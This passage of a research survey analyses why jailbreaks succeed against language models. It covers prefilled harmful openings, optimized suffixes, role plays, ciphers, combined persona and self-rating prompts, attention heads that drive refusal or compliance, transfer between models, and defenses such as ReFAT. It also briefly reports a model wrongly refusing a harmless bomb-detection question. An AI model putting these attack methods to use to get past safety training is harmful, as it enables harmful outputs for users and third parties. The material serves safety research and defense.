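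The base models also seemed much safer when the researchers started a refusal for them. Llama 2's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply began with an apology and the first words of a refusal. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed by teaching them to start one. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

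When the researchers instead started the Llama 2 chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of the outputs were harmful. With 40 tokens, 57.0% were harmful. A compliant opening therefore makes harm much more likely but does not guarantee it.

Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the opening of a reply matters. Six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the first tokens. In a separate experiment, penalizing changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later ones lightly held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

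### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start explaining how to break into a house and then stop. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for the missing examples, because it scores replies the model itself produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at stopping partway through a harmful reply.

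*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, based on how imitation training works. The training signal for a target token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a word in the middle 0.95, the signals are proportional to 0.99 and 0.05, so training mostly changes the opening of the refusal.

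Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but they acknowledge that it fell short of near-certainty. They argue that a probability of 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many words would fit. But at 0.5 the training signal is still half its maximum, so learning at later positions would be weaker but would not stop. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also predicts weaker learning at later positions, partly because early tokens influence all later predictions and so receive training signals from several parts of the formula.

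A stronger training signal at later positions wouldn't be enough, because the later tokens in an ordinary refusal follow a refusal that is already under way. Learning them better would teach the model to finish refusing, but not to abandon a harmful answer it has begun. The lack of examples showing a model doing that matters more here than the weak signal.

### Teaching a model to turn back

To supply those examples, Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama 2's chat version on the refusal alone. The rest of the time, they put 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal and trained the model to switch to it. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its usefulness. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

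| Attack | Original model | After the added training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens already written | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens already written | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

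The training only slightly reduced the quality of the model's answers to ordinary requests, which beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, so the training's effect did extend further into the answer.

The training nearly eliminated forced openings, as expected, since they are the attack most like the new examples. Suffix attacks held up better, with success rates falling by about half on HEx-PHI requests and by about 70% on AdvBench requests. Suffixes are usually optimized to produce an agreeable opening, but their success evidently depends on more than the model's inability to break off a reply. Some of the gains may also come from the ordinary refusals in the new data, which would help even without the harmful openings.

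Later work shows that how far into a reply safety training takes effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 with standard direct preference optimization and 9.0 with a staged version. The staged version also made the models more resistant to forced openings.

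A model can switch to a harmful answer even after refusing for many tokens. Lyu and colleagues showed this by inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and having the model continue from there. This attack requires control over the text of the reply, which many chat services don't allow. But it shows that the model tends to continue whatever the most recent text has started, wherever that text appears. Lyu and colleagues therefore propose training models to recover from harmful text at any point in a reply.

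### Heads that affirm and heads that refuse

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, followed both tendencies through the answer. They ran seven kinds of attack on five Llama and Vicuna models. First, they trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and found the words that the resulting directions made more likely, such as "Sure" and "Sorry" for Llama 2 7B. They then scored each attention head by how much it favored the refusing word over the agreeing one:

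refusal score = (head's contribution to "Sorry") − (head's contribution to "Sure")

In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows the activity of the refusing and agreeing heads in two models under each attack. A value of 1 is the refusing head's usual level on harmful prompts or the agreeing head's usual level on harmless ones.

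| Prompt | Llama 2 7B, agreeing | Llama 2 7B, refusing | Vicuna 7B, agreeing | Vicuna 7B, refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Harmful, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
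| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, but their measurements vary by attack and model. On Llama 2, GCG and PAIR raised the agreeing signal and left the refusing one at full strength. GPTFuzz, which mutates existing jailbreaks, did nearly the reverse. DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, raised the agreeing signal and weakened the refusing one. On Vicuna, however, GPTFuzz left the refusing head fully active.

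The GCG result also appears to conflict with *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), which reports that jailbreaks reduce the combined influence of Llama 2's eight most important safety heads. Those heads were chosen separately for each prompt, so a single refusing head could stay active while the others lost influence.

Across attacks, the combined shift in the two heads correlated with how harmless the prompt was, as measured by the probe. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. Some correlation is expected because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the words, then used those words to choose the heads.

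Tracking the heads token by token revealed two kinds of successful jailbreak. In a DeepInception example, activity in Llama 2's refusing head stayed low throughout, and the model answered directly. In an AutoDAN example, the head was active at first and the model began to refuse, but the activity then faded and the model answered the harmful request. A model can therefore abandon a refusal as well as a harmful answer, and a judge that reads only the first sentence would miss this kind of jailbreak.

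*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* tested the opposition more directly by changing the heads' activity. Its attack moves a short piece of text from the user's message past the marker that ends the user's turn, so the model treats it as the start of its own reply. The researchers switched off the most important heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if attacks then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if they succeeded less often.

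On Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold lowered this to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The two kinds of head are opposed partly by definition, but these results show that amplification can move the success rate in either direction. The test replies were only 32 tokens long, so the results show which heads affect the start of an answer but provide little evidence about whether the model would have stopped later.

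The safety heads also had different functions in the two models tested. The researchers asked each model whether requests were harmful, with the answers reversed as in Zhao and colleagues' test. Switching off Llama 2's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it recognized from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, switching them off made no difference, but amplifying them lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused instead of answering the question.

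### Turning back at a sentence break

Anthropic has traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku begins to comply with a jailbreak and then stops. The prompt hid a dangerous word in an acronym. The model spelled out the word piece by piece without first representing it as a whole, so nothing triggered a refusal. It then started to give instructions and refused only when it reached a new sentence.

Features for harmful requests activated once the model had restated the request in its own text. In the middle of a sentence, however, grammar strongly favored finishing it. Features associated with the start of a sentence helped produce the word "However", which led into the refusal. The jailbreak was somewhat more effective when the reply contained no punctuation, which also suggests that sentence breaks matter.

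A rise in the harm signal during an answer therefore doesn't immediately lead to a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that the signal grows as an answer continues, but is clear only when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The signal is much weaker in the ordinary words of the answer.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which the model refused a prompt that spelled out the dangerous word with spaces between the letters. It still refused when the researchers changed the request to a harmless one about detecting bombs, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. The tracing suggests that the model had begun a refusal and supplied "creating" because the refusal had to name something harmful. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the model named bomb detection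 instead. The tendency to finish what the text has started can therefore produce a mistaken refusal as well as a harmful answer. The evidence comes from a few prompts on one model, and Anthropic presents the second case as preliminary.

### Competing objectives or a gap in training?

Deng and colleagues, who studied continuation heads, attribute the attack to competition between the model's tendency to continue text and its trained tendency to refuse. This is close to what Wei and colleagues meant by competing objectives. The experiments on these heads support the explanation, since strengthening either tendency changes the outcome.

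Yet the success of the recovery examples suggests mismatched generalization. The model can continue a reply that has begun to comply, but safety training hardly covers such replies. A few hundred examples largely filled this gap, with little loss of usefulness. We would expect a worse trade-off between safety and usefulness if pretraining and safety conflicted in a way that training couldn't resolve.

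For forced openings, the two causes seem to be parts of one explanation. The model's tendency to continue produces the harmful text, and safety training does little to stop it at that point. Lyu and colleagues' argument connects the causes further, because the same tendency makes a refusal easy to continue, so the model learns less from the refusal's later tokens. "Shallow" describes where safety training has its effect and needn't be a third cause.

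Shallow safety training also can't explain every jailbreak. Some attacks disguise a request so that the model doesn't recognize the harm, as CodeAttack seems to do before the answer begins. The model then has no reason to refuse at the opening, and the depth of its safety training matters only if the answer itself reveals the harm. Shallow training may well be a shared reason that forced openings, many suffixes and lucky random samples work, but these are one group of attacks among several.

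### Models that reason before they reply

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the reply, so the decision to refuse doesn't have to depend on the reply's first words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied where this decision forms in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain agreed much more than replies from different chains, so the outcome isn't settled before the reasoning begins.

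The researchers then cut off the chains of reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish each shortened chain ten times. They used prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain, so the results may not hold for requests that a model always refuses. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.00 out of 1 when the opening described someone else asking the question, and 0.98 when the model seemed to take up the question as its own. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

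For the Llama model, reasoning may just move the problem from the reply to the chain of thought before it. The opening of the chain can influence the outcome much as the opening of a reply does in an ordinary chat model.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found the important change at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the thinking. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Switching off 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often.

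Both studies included the same Llama model, yet one found that the first sentence often determined the outcome and the other found a refusal signal that lasted almost to the end. The probe may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues trained it on harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so it could have learned to detect harm as well as refusal. Its score could then stay high because of the harm, even when the reasoning is already heading toward an answer. The studies also used different prompts, which could account for the difference.

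Reasoning gives developers another place to apply safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the important decision near the start but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request. In its experiments, overwriting the assessment's verdict could make the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who could edit that text would still have considerable influence. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead trains the reasoning and the answer together. The resulting model differs strongly from its base model throughout the output on safety prompts but stays close to it on general prompts.

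## Transfer between models, compound attacks and growing capability

Most studies of activations, attention heads and opening words examine one model at a time, usually a small one. Comparing models also helps test whether jailbreaks exploit a weakness that safety training generally leaves or accidental gaps specific to each model. A prompt that works on one model should often work on others if the weakness is general, but rarely if each model has its own gaps.

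### Do similar models have the same weaknesses?

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested 33 attacks on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Angell (2026), who led the study, said in a talk that the researchers applied every attack to 313 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each prompt and had a language model score them.

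To measure how similar two models are, they ran about 10,000 harmless prompts through both. In each model, they recorded the activation at the last token of every prompt, in a layer partway through the network. They then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they give a prompt the same neighbors:

similarity = average over prompts of |N_A ∩ N_B| / 100

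Here N_A and N_B are the sets of the prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in models A and B. If the two sets share 28 neighbors, the prompt's score is 0.28, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The measure works even when the models' activations differ in length or the models split text into different tokens.

More similar models tended to share more jailbreaks. Angell calls the correlation loose, though it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair had low transfer. But the most similar pairs usually come from the same family, and their developer may have reused safety data as well as pretraining data. Shared safety training could therefore explain the correlation.

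A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet the two versions would refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist, but argued that because harmless prompts are a weaker measure of similarity, finding a correlation with them is stronger evidence.

The other predictor of transfer was how well an attack worked on the first model. This is less surprising, because many models will answer mild requests with little persuasion. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* links the transfer of optimized suffixes to three properties, one of which depends only on the prompt without the suffix.

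Two models can also place the same prompts near each other but represent them along different directions. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) analyzes two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. Suppose the second network rotates all its activations and its next layer undoes the rotation. Any prompt that jailbreaks one network will jailbreak the other, and their similarity score will be 1 because rotation doesn't change distances. But a vector that steers the first network may do something unrelated in the second. In the paper's experiments, attacks built from one language model's activations jailbroke that model but failed on others. So even if a prompt transfers, a refusal direction may not, unless researchers first map one model's activations onto the other's, as Bosco and Srinivasan did with Falcon-Mamba.

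### Making one model resemble another

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell's group used distillation to make three pairs of models more alike. In each pair, they fine-tuned a smaller "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers to harmless prompts. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

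Distillation changed only the student, so the teacher was as vulnerable as before. Transfer here measures how often the prompts that worked well on the student also worked on the teacher. Suppose five prompts jailbreak the student and two of them also jailbreak the teacher, so transfer is 40%. If distillation teaches the student to resist two prompts that the teacher already resisted, three still work on the student and transfer rises to 67%. An attack's success on the student now better predicts its success on the teacher.

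The AIM role play worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B and poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation from Llama, Qwen resisted AIM much better, so some prompts that had worked on Qwen but not on Llama stopped working on Qwen too.

Angell found this result especially interesting because the training had included no jailbreaks. It did include about one refusal for every ten harmless examples, because students trained only on harmless answers stopped refusing. Those refusals may have helped Qwen resist AIM, or, as another listener suggested, any fine-tuning of this kind might have done so. Repeating the experiment with a teacher that AIM does jailbreak, such as a Gemma 2 model, would help settle this, because Qwen should stay vulnerable if it takes on its teacher's weaknesses.

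A second experiment gives better evidence of causation. The researchers optimized new suffixes on the students before and after distillation, and the ones optimized after distillation transferred better. The gain was marginal for the smallest pair and about 50% or more for the larger ones. Because the attacks changed, the result can't come only from sorting a fixed set of prompts differently. However, the experiment covered only three pairs, and the researchers used the best checkpoint from each training run.

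### Role plays, ciphers and lenient judges

Persona-style jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers did. The study's explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

A simpler explanation is that some of the models couldn't read the ciphers. In one of Angell's examples, the model received a request for help taking over someone's computer with the vowels removed, and replied with ordinary advice about remote login. The attack failed, but that doesn't show the model would have refused if it had understood the request. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with Base64 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fairer comparison would include only models that can answer harmless questions in the same cipher.

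Persona attacks don't transfer everywhere either. AIM worked very well on between three and six of the 20 models and was much weaker on the rest. Angell suspects that different attacks work through different mechanisms, even if they all depend in some way on how models represent text.

A lenient judge can also exaggerate transfer. One that checks only for refusals would count the remote login reply as a jailbreak. Suppose 10% of a model's replies to encoded requests are harmful, 50% are confused and 40% are refusals. A strict judge reports a success rate of 10%, and a lenient one reports 60%. If a second model is equally confused, the lenient judge's scores suggest that both models have the same weakness, although they share only an inability to read the prompt. The researchers had this problem in their own experiments and adopted the stricter judge from Souly and colleagues.

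Chance affects the results too. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten replies' scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A study that samples one reply per model could easily record a failure to transfer when a second try would have succeeded. Angell now considers even ten replies far too few to estimate how often rare harmful answers occur.

### Combining techniques that fail alone

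Combinations of jailbreak techniques can work on many models. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports that adding persona prompts to persuasive ones raised success rates by 10–30% across different models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* examines whether techniques that a model resists separately can succeed together, and whether this reveals a gap in its safety training.

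The study tested the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B with ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm. Its three techniques were asking the model to compare harmful and harmless answers as if for teaching, giving it an expert persona, and asking it to rate its own answer.

| Techniques | Categories in which the attack succeeded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
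| Comparison and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Comparison and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The increase from 14.3% to 71.4% is a difference of four categories. Even if the comparison's one successful category was also among the five successes, chance would produce a result that lopsided about one time in eight. The paper doesn't specify how many of the ten prompts had to work for a category to count.

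Adding the persona to the other two techniques made no difference. Self-rating seems to have contributed most and might have done nearly as well on its own, but the study reports no results for self-rating alone, the persona alone or plain requests.

The paper attributes its results to mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle each technique but not the combinations. It also proposes that the extra tasks overload the model and leave too little capacity for reasoning about safety. If the cause is a gap in training, adding examples of the combinations should close it. Overload would instead mean that equally demanding tasks unrelated to jailbreaking should also weaken refusal, and that models with more capacity should be harder to overload. The study tested none of these predictions.

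Competing objectives could explain the results as well, because a teaching purpose and an expert role both give the model reasons to help. A combination can even succeed without the techniques interacting at all. Suppose the log-odds that a model complies are −4 for a plain request, and each technique adds 2.5. With k techniques,

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 2.5k))

The model complies 1.8% of the time with no jailbreak technique, 18% with one and 73% with two. Each technique raises the log-odds of compliance by the same amount whether or not the other is present, yet two together succeed about four times as often as one.

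Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play results allow a rough check. Adding the separate effects of the scenario and the closing instructions on this scale gives a predicted harmful-answer rate of about 35% when both are present. The actual rate was 65.8%, so the two parts seem to have reinforced each other, although averaging over models and prompts can distort this calculation. The same check for GPT-OSS-20B would require single-technique results that are missing from the compound study.

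### How much ability survives a jailbreak

If jailbreaks overload a model, it should also get worse at the task it was asked to do. This loss of accuracy is known as the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using five Claude models from Anthropic, where they work. They ran five multiple-choice tests of biology and other science with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers rather than academic papers. For each jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

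They define the relative loss as

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The table compares the weakest model with the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. Accuracy under jailbreaks is the average over all 28, in percent.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
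| WMDP Bio | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT Text | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

The mean relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Most of Opus 4.6's loss was on CloningScenarios, which involves long, multi-step procedures. Its mean loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. Thinking effort also affected the loss. Opus 4.6 lost about 11% on its standard setting, nearly the same as Opus 4.5.

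Differences in the ability to decode ciphers explain much of the gap between models. When Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with performance on the task (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly on models stronger than Haiku 4.5. Optimized suffixes had almost no effect on accuracy even on Haiku, as we might expect, since they leave the question readable.

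Some evidence supports the idea that jailbreaks work by overloading the model. Jailbreaks that added more text caused larger performance losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and the pattern held for attacks with and without ciphers. The stronger models also tended to lose more on tests that require more reasoning, though five tests are too few to establish this. But an attack that barely affects Opus 4.6's accuracy on hard science questions is unlikely to succeed by exhausting its capacity. Overload is more plausible for a smaller model such as GPT-OSS-20B.

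The relative loss counts lucky guesses as retained ability. GPQA offers four choices, so a model that understood nothing would still score about 25%. If only accuracy above that level is counted, Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its accuracy on GPQA instead of 39%, and Opus 4.6 lost 8% instead of 6%. The two-turn prompts also gave the answer choices in plain text, so a model that couldn't decode the question could still pick the answer that looked most likely. The gap between weak and strong models may therefore be larger than reported.

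These figures measure how much accuracy the models lost on harmless questions, not how often a jailbreak succeeds. The models had no reason to refuse these questions, so a jailbreak could leave accuracy unchanged and still never get a harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful requests.

Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards worked as an agent on open-ended biology research under nine jailbreaks. Its score fell by 40% on average. For the cipher jailbreaks, the researchers told the agent to use the cipher throughout, but it did so only part of the time.

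Zhu and colleagues show that stronger models can read more kinds of disguised text, which fits the 2023 observation that encoding attacks appear as models scale up. Their finding doesn't establish whether the models also fail to refuse, which has to be measured by success rates on harmful requests.

### Which attacks still work on frontier models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attack success rates for three Anthropic models, shown in the table as percentages. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

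| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (branching search) | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.66 | 4.70 | Not tested |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not tested |

(The PAIR run on Fable 5 covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories of harm.)

The fixed templates include Base64, other ciphers, split-up requests and a DAN-style role play. These are standard examples of both competing objectives and mismatched generalization, but hardly any of them work. The attacks that still succeed reword each request, usually within one or two rounds. Whether an attack works now seems to depend more on how familiar its wording is than on which of the two causes it supposedly exploits.

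So although frontier models are better at decoding text, this hasn't made them easy to jailbreak with familiar encodings. Franco's templates don't show how the models would handle a cipher invented for the attack.

The findings of the activation studies may not carry over to frontier systems. Ball and colleagues' evidence for a shared mechanism came mainly from small chat models and from attacks such as AIM and instructions not to refuse. Their explanation could be right for Vicuna and still not explain how a persuasively rewritten request works on Fable 5.1. Frontier models can also understand disguised requests that small models cannot, and many reason before they reply, so the same prompt may affect them differently.

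Some findings seem to extend beyond small models. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, like small open models, tended to continue a response it had begun. The link between model similarity and jailbreak transfer was also clearer among larger models. These results give reason to expect general mechanisms to carry over, such as a refusal signal or the tendency to keep complying after a compliant opening. There is less reason to expect particular vectors or attention heads to carry over, since attacks on activations can fail to transfer even between models that respond alike to the same prompts.

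Nobody has published a test of jailbreak vectors on a frontier model using the attacks that still work against it. For closed models, only the developer has the access needed to run such a test.

### Training or added filters?

Success rates measure a whole system, which can include filters as well as the trained model. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and made that margin wider than for earlier models. Franco sent prompts through an ordinary interface and so couldn't see which part of the system stopped an attack.

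Under TAP, Fable 5 gave no reply to about 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model did answer, TAP succeeded about 10% of the time on both, so Fable 5's advantage against TAP came mostly from not replying, possibly because of filters. Persuasion succeeded on 3.1% of the prompts Opus 4.8 answered and 0.7% of those Fable 5 answered. Because these figures leave out unanswered prompts, missing replies can't explain the difference, though better training might.

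Fable 5.1 did much worse against persuasion, which succeeded on 9.5% of answered prompts. Part of the increase may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer model to write the persuasive prompts for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that the model itself also changed. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards. On harmful requests made in a single message, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the text an application gives the model before the user's message, improved the results. Some of a deployed model's resistance therefore comes from these instructions rather than from its training or a separate filter.

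That card's summary separates single-turn from multi-turn requests but doesn't break down success by attack family. OpenAI sorts one set of results for GPT-5.6 by type of prohibited content. It built that test around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real users and human testers. This is evidence of progress, but a single score for many kinds of attack can't show whether developers fixed one common weakness or several separate ones.

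*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that closed frontier models ranked differently under single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so the choice of test can change which model looks safest. 0DIN, a company that sells tools for testing AI security, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because 0DIN lost access before it finished testing. Fable 5's filters may also account for some of the drop, so the counts don't measure improvements in training alone.

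Running the same attacks on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would be more informative, because any consistent difference would have to come from the safeguards around the model. Breaking down the results by attack family would then show which attacks the model resists without Fable's extra filters.

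## Defenses built on the proposed mechanisms

Outside researchers can change one part of an open model's training and test the model again, which they can't do with a commercial system. This makes a defense a useful test of an explanation of why attacks work. If attacks work by weakening a particular signal, protecting that signal should also stop attacks that were not in the training data.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

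In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that many kinds of attack work by lowering a model's activation along the refusal direction. They tested GCG suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In all but the earliest layers, successful attacks moved the activations partly away from the refusal direction. The researchers then put the lost signal back:

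h ← h − (r̂ · h) r̂ + c r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the average reading for plain harmful requests. In the earlier two-number example, this moves the disguised request from (1.2, 2.5) to (3, 2.5). Success rates fell sharply for all four kinds of attack.

This is close to the experiment needed to show whether attacks share a component, but as with jailbreak vectors, the added signal could cause a refusal regardless of how the attack worked. Yu and colleagues report that the change barely affected scores on MMLU and a conversation test. This is surprising because Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. The table of scores labels the change as removing the direction, so the scores may not show the effect of restoring it.

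Their defense, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. Every four training steps, the researchers compute a new refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training keeps changing the activations. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests. Half of the time, they remove the direction from the later layers while the model processes the request. They also train on harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss is

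L = −½ E[log π(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)] − ½ E[log π(refusal | harmful request)] − E[log π(answer | harmless request)]

After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed. The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 examples from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so all four attack families were new to the model.

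The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Refusal training" uses the same data without removing the direction. The last column is the share of held-out XSTest requests that the model didn't answer.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 2.8 |
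| with refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 3.6 |
| with ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 7.6 |
| with refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 11.6 |
| with ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 10.8 |
| with refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
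| with ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 11.3 |

ReFAT cut GCG's success rate by about half on Llama and by 70–80% on the other two models, compared with refusal training. It clearly helped against human-written templates only on Mistral. The models lost little usefulness. MMLU scores changed by less than a point, and the largest drop on the conversation test was from 7.24 to 6.98.

The results fit the explanation, but methods that don't use a refusal direction sometimes did as well. Two of them search for small changes to the model's internal numbers that make it misbehave, then train the model to resist those changes. On Llama, GCG succeeded against these two methods 11.8% and 9.1% of the time, slightly less often than against ReFAT, though ReFAT did better against PAIR and needed far less computation. The attack families also weren't completely held out, because Yu and colleagues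 chose ReFAT's settings partly by comparing attack success on a small set of requests.

The result for PAIR seems to conflict with *HARC*, which found that PAIR left refusal active on a similar Llama model. ReFAT may help anyway because its "refusal" direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it could include some of the harmfulness signal. If so, ReFAT also trains a model to refuse when that signal is weak.

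Some GCG attacks still worked on the Llama model trained with ReFAT, and several of these made it answer in Italian or in very informal English. The researchers had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied language. This looks like mismatched generalization again, even though the defense targets a signal inside the model.

### Connecting harmfulness to refusal

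ReFAT teaches a model to manage without a signal that attackers can weaken. The training method in *HARC* instead strengthens the harmfulness and refusal signals together, so that an attacker has to suppress both. For a harmful request, the loss is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refuse)

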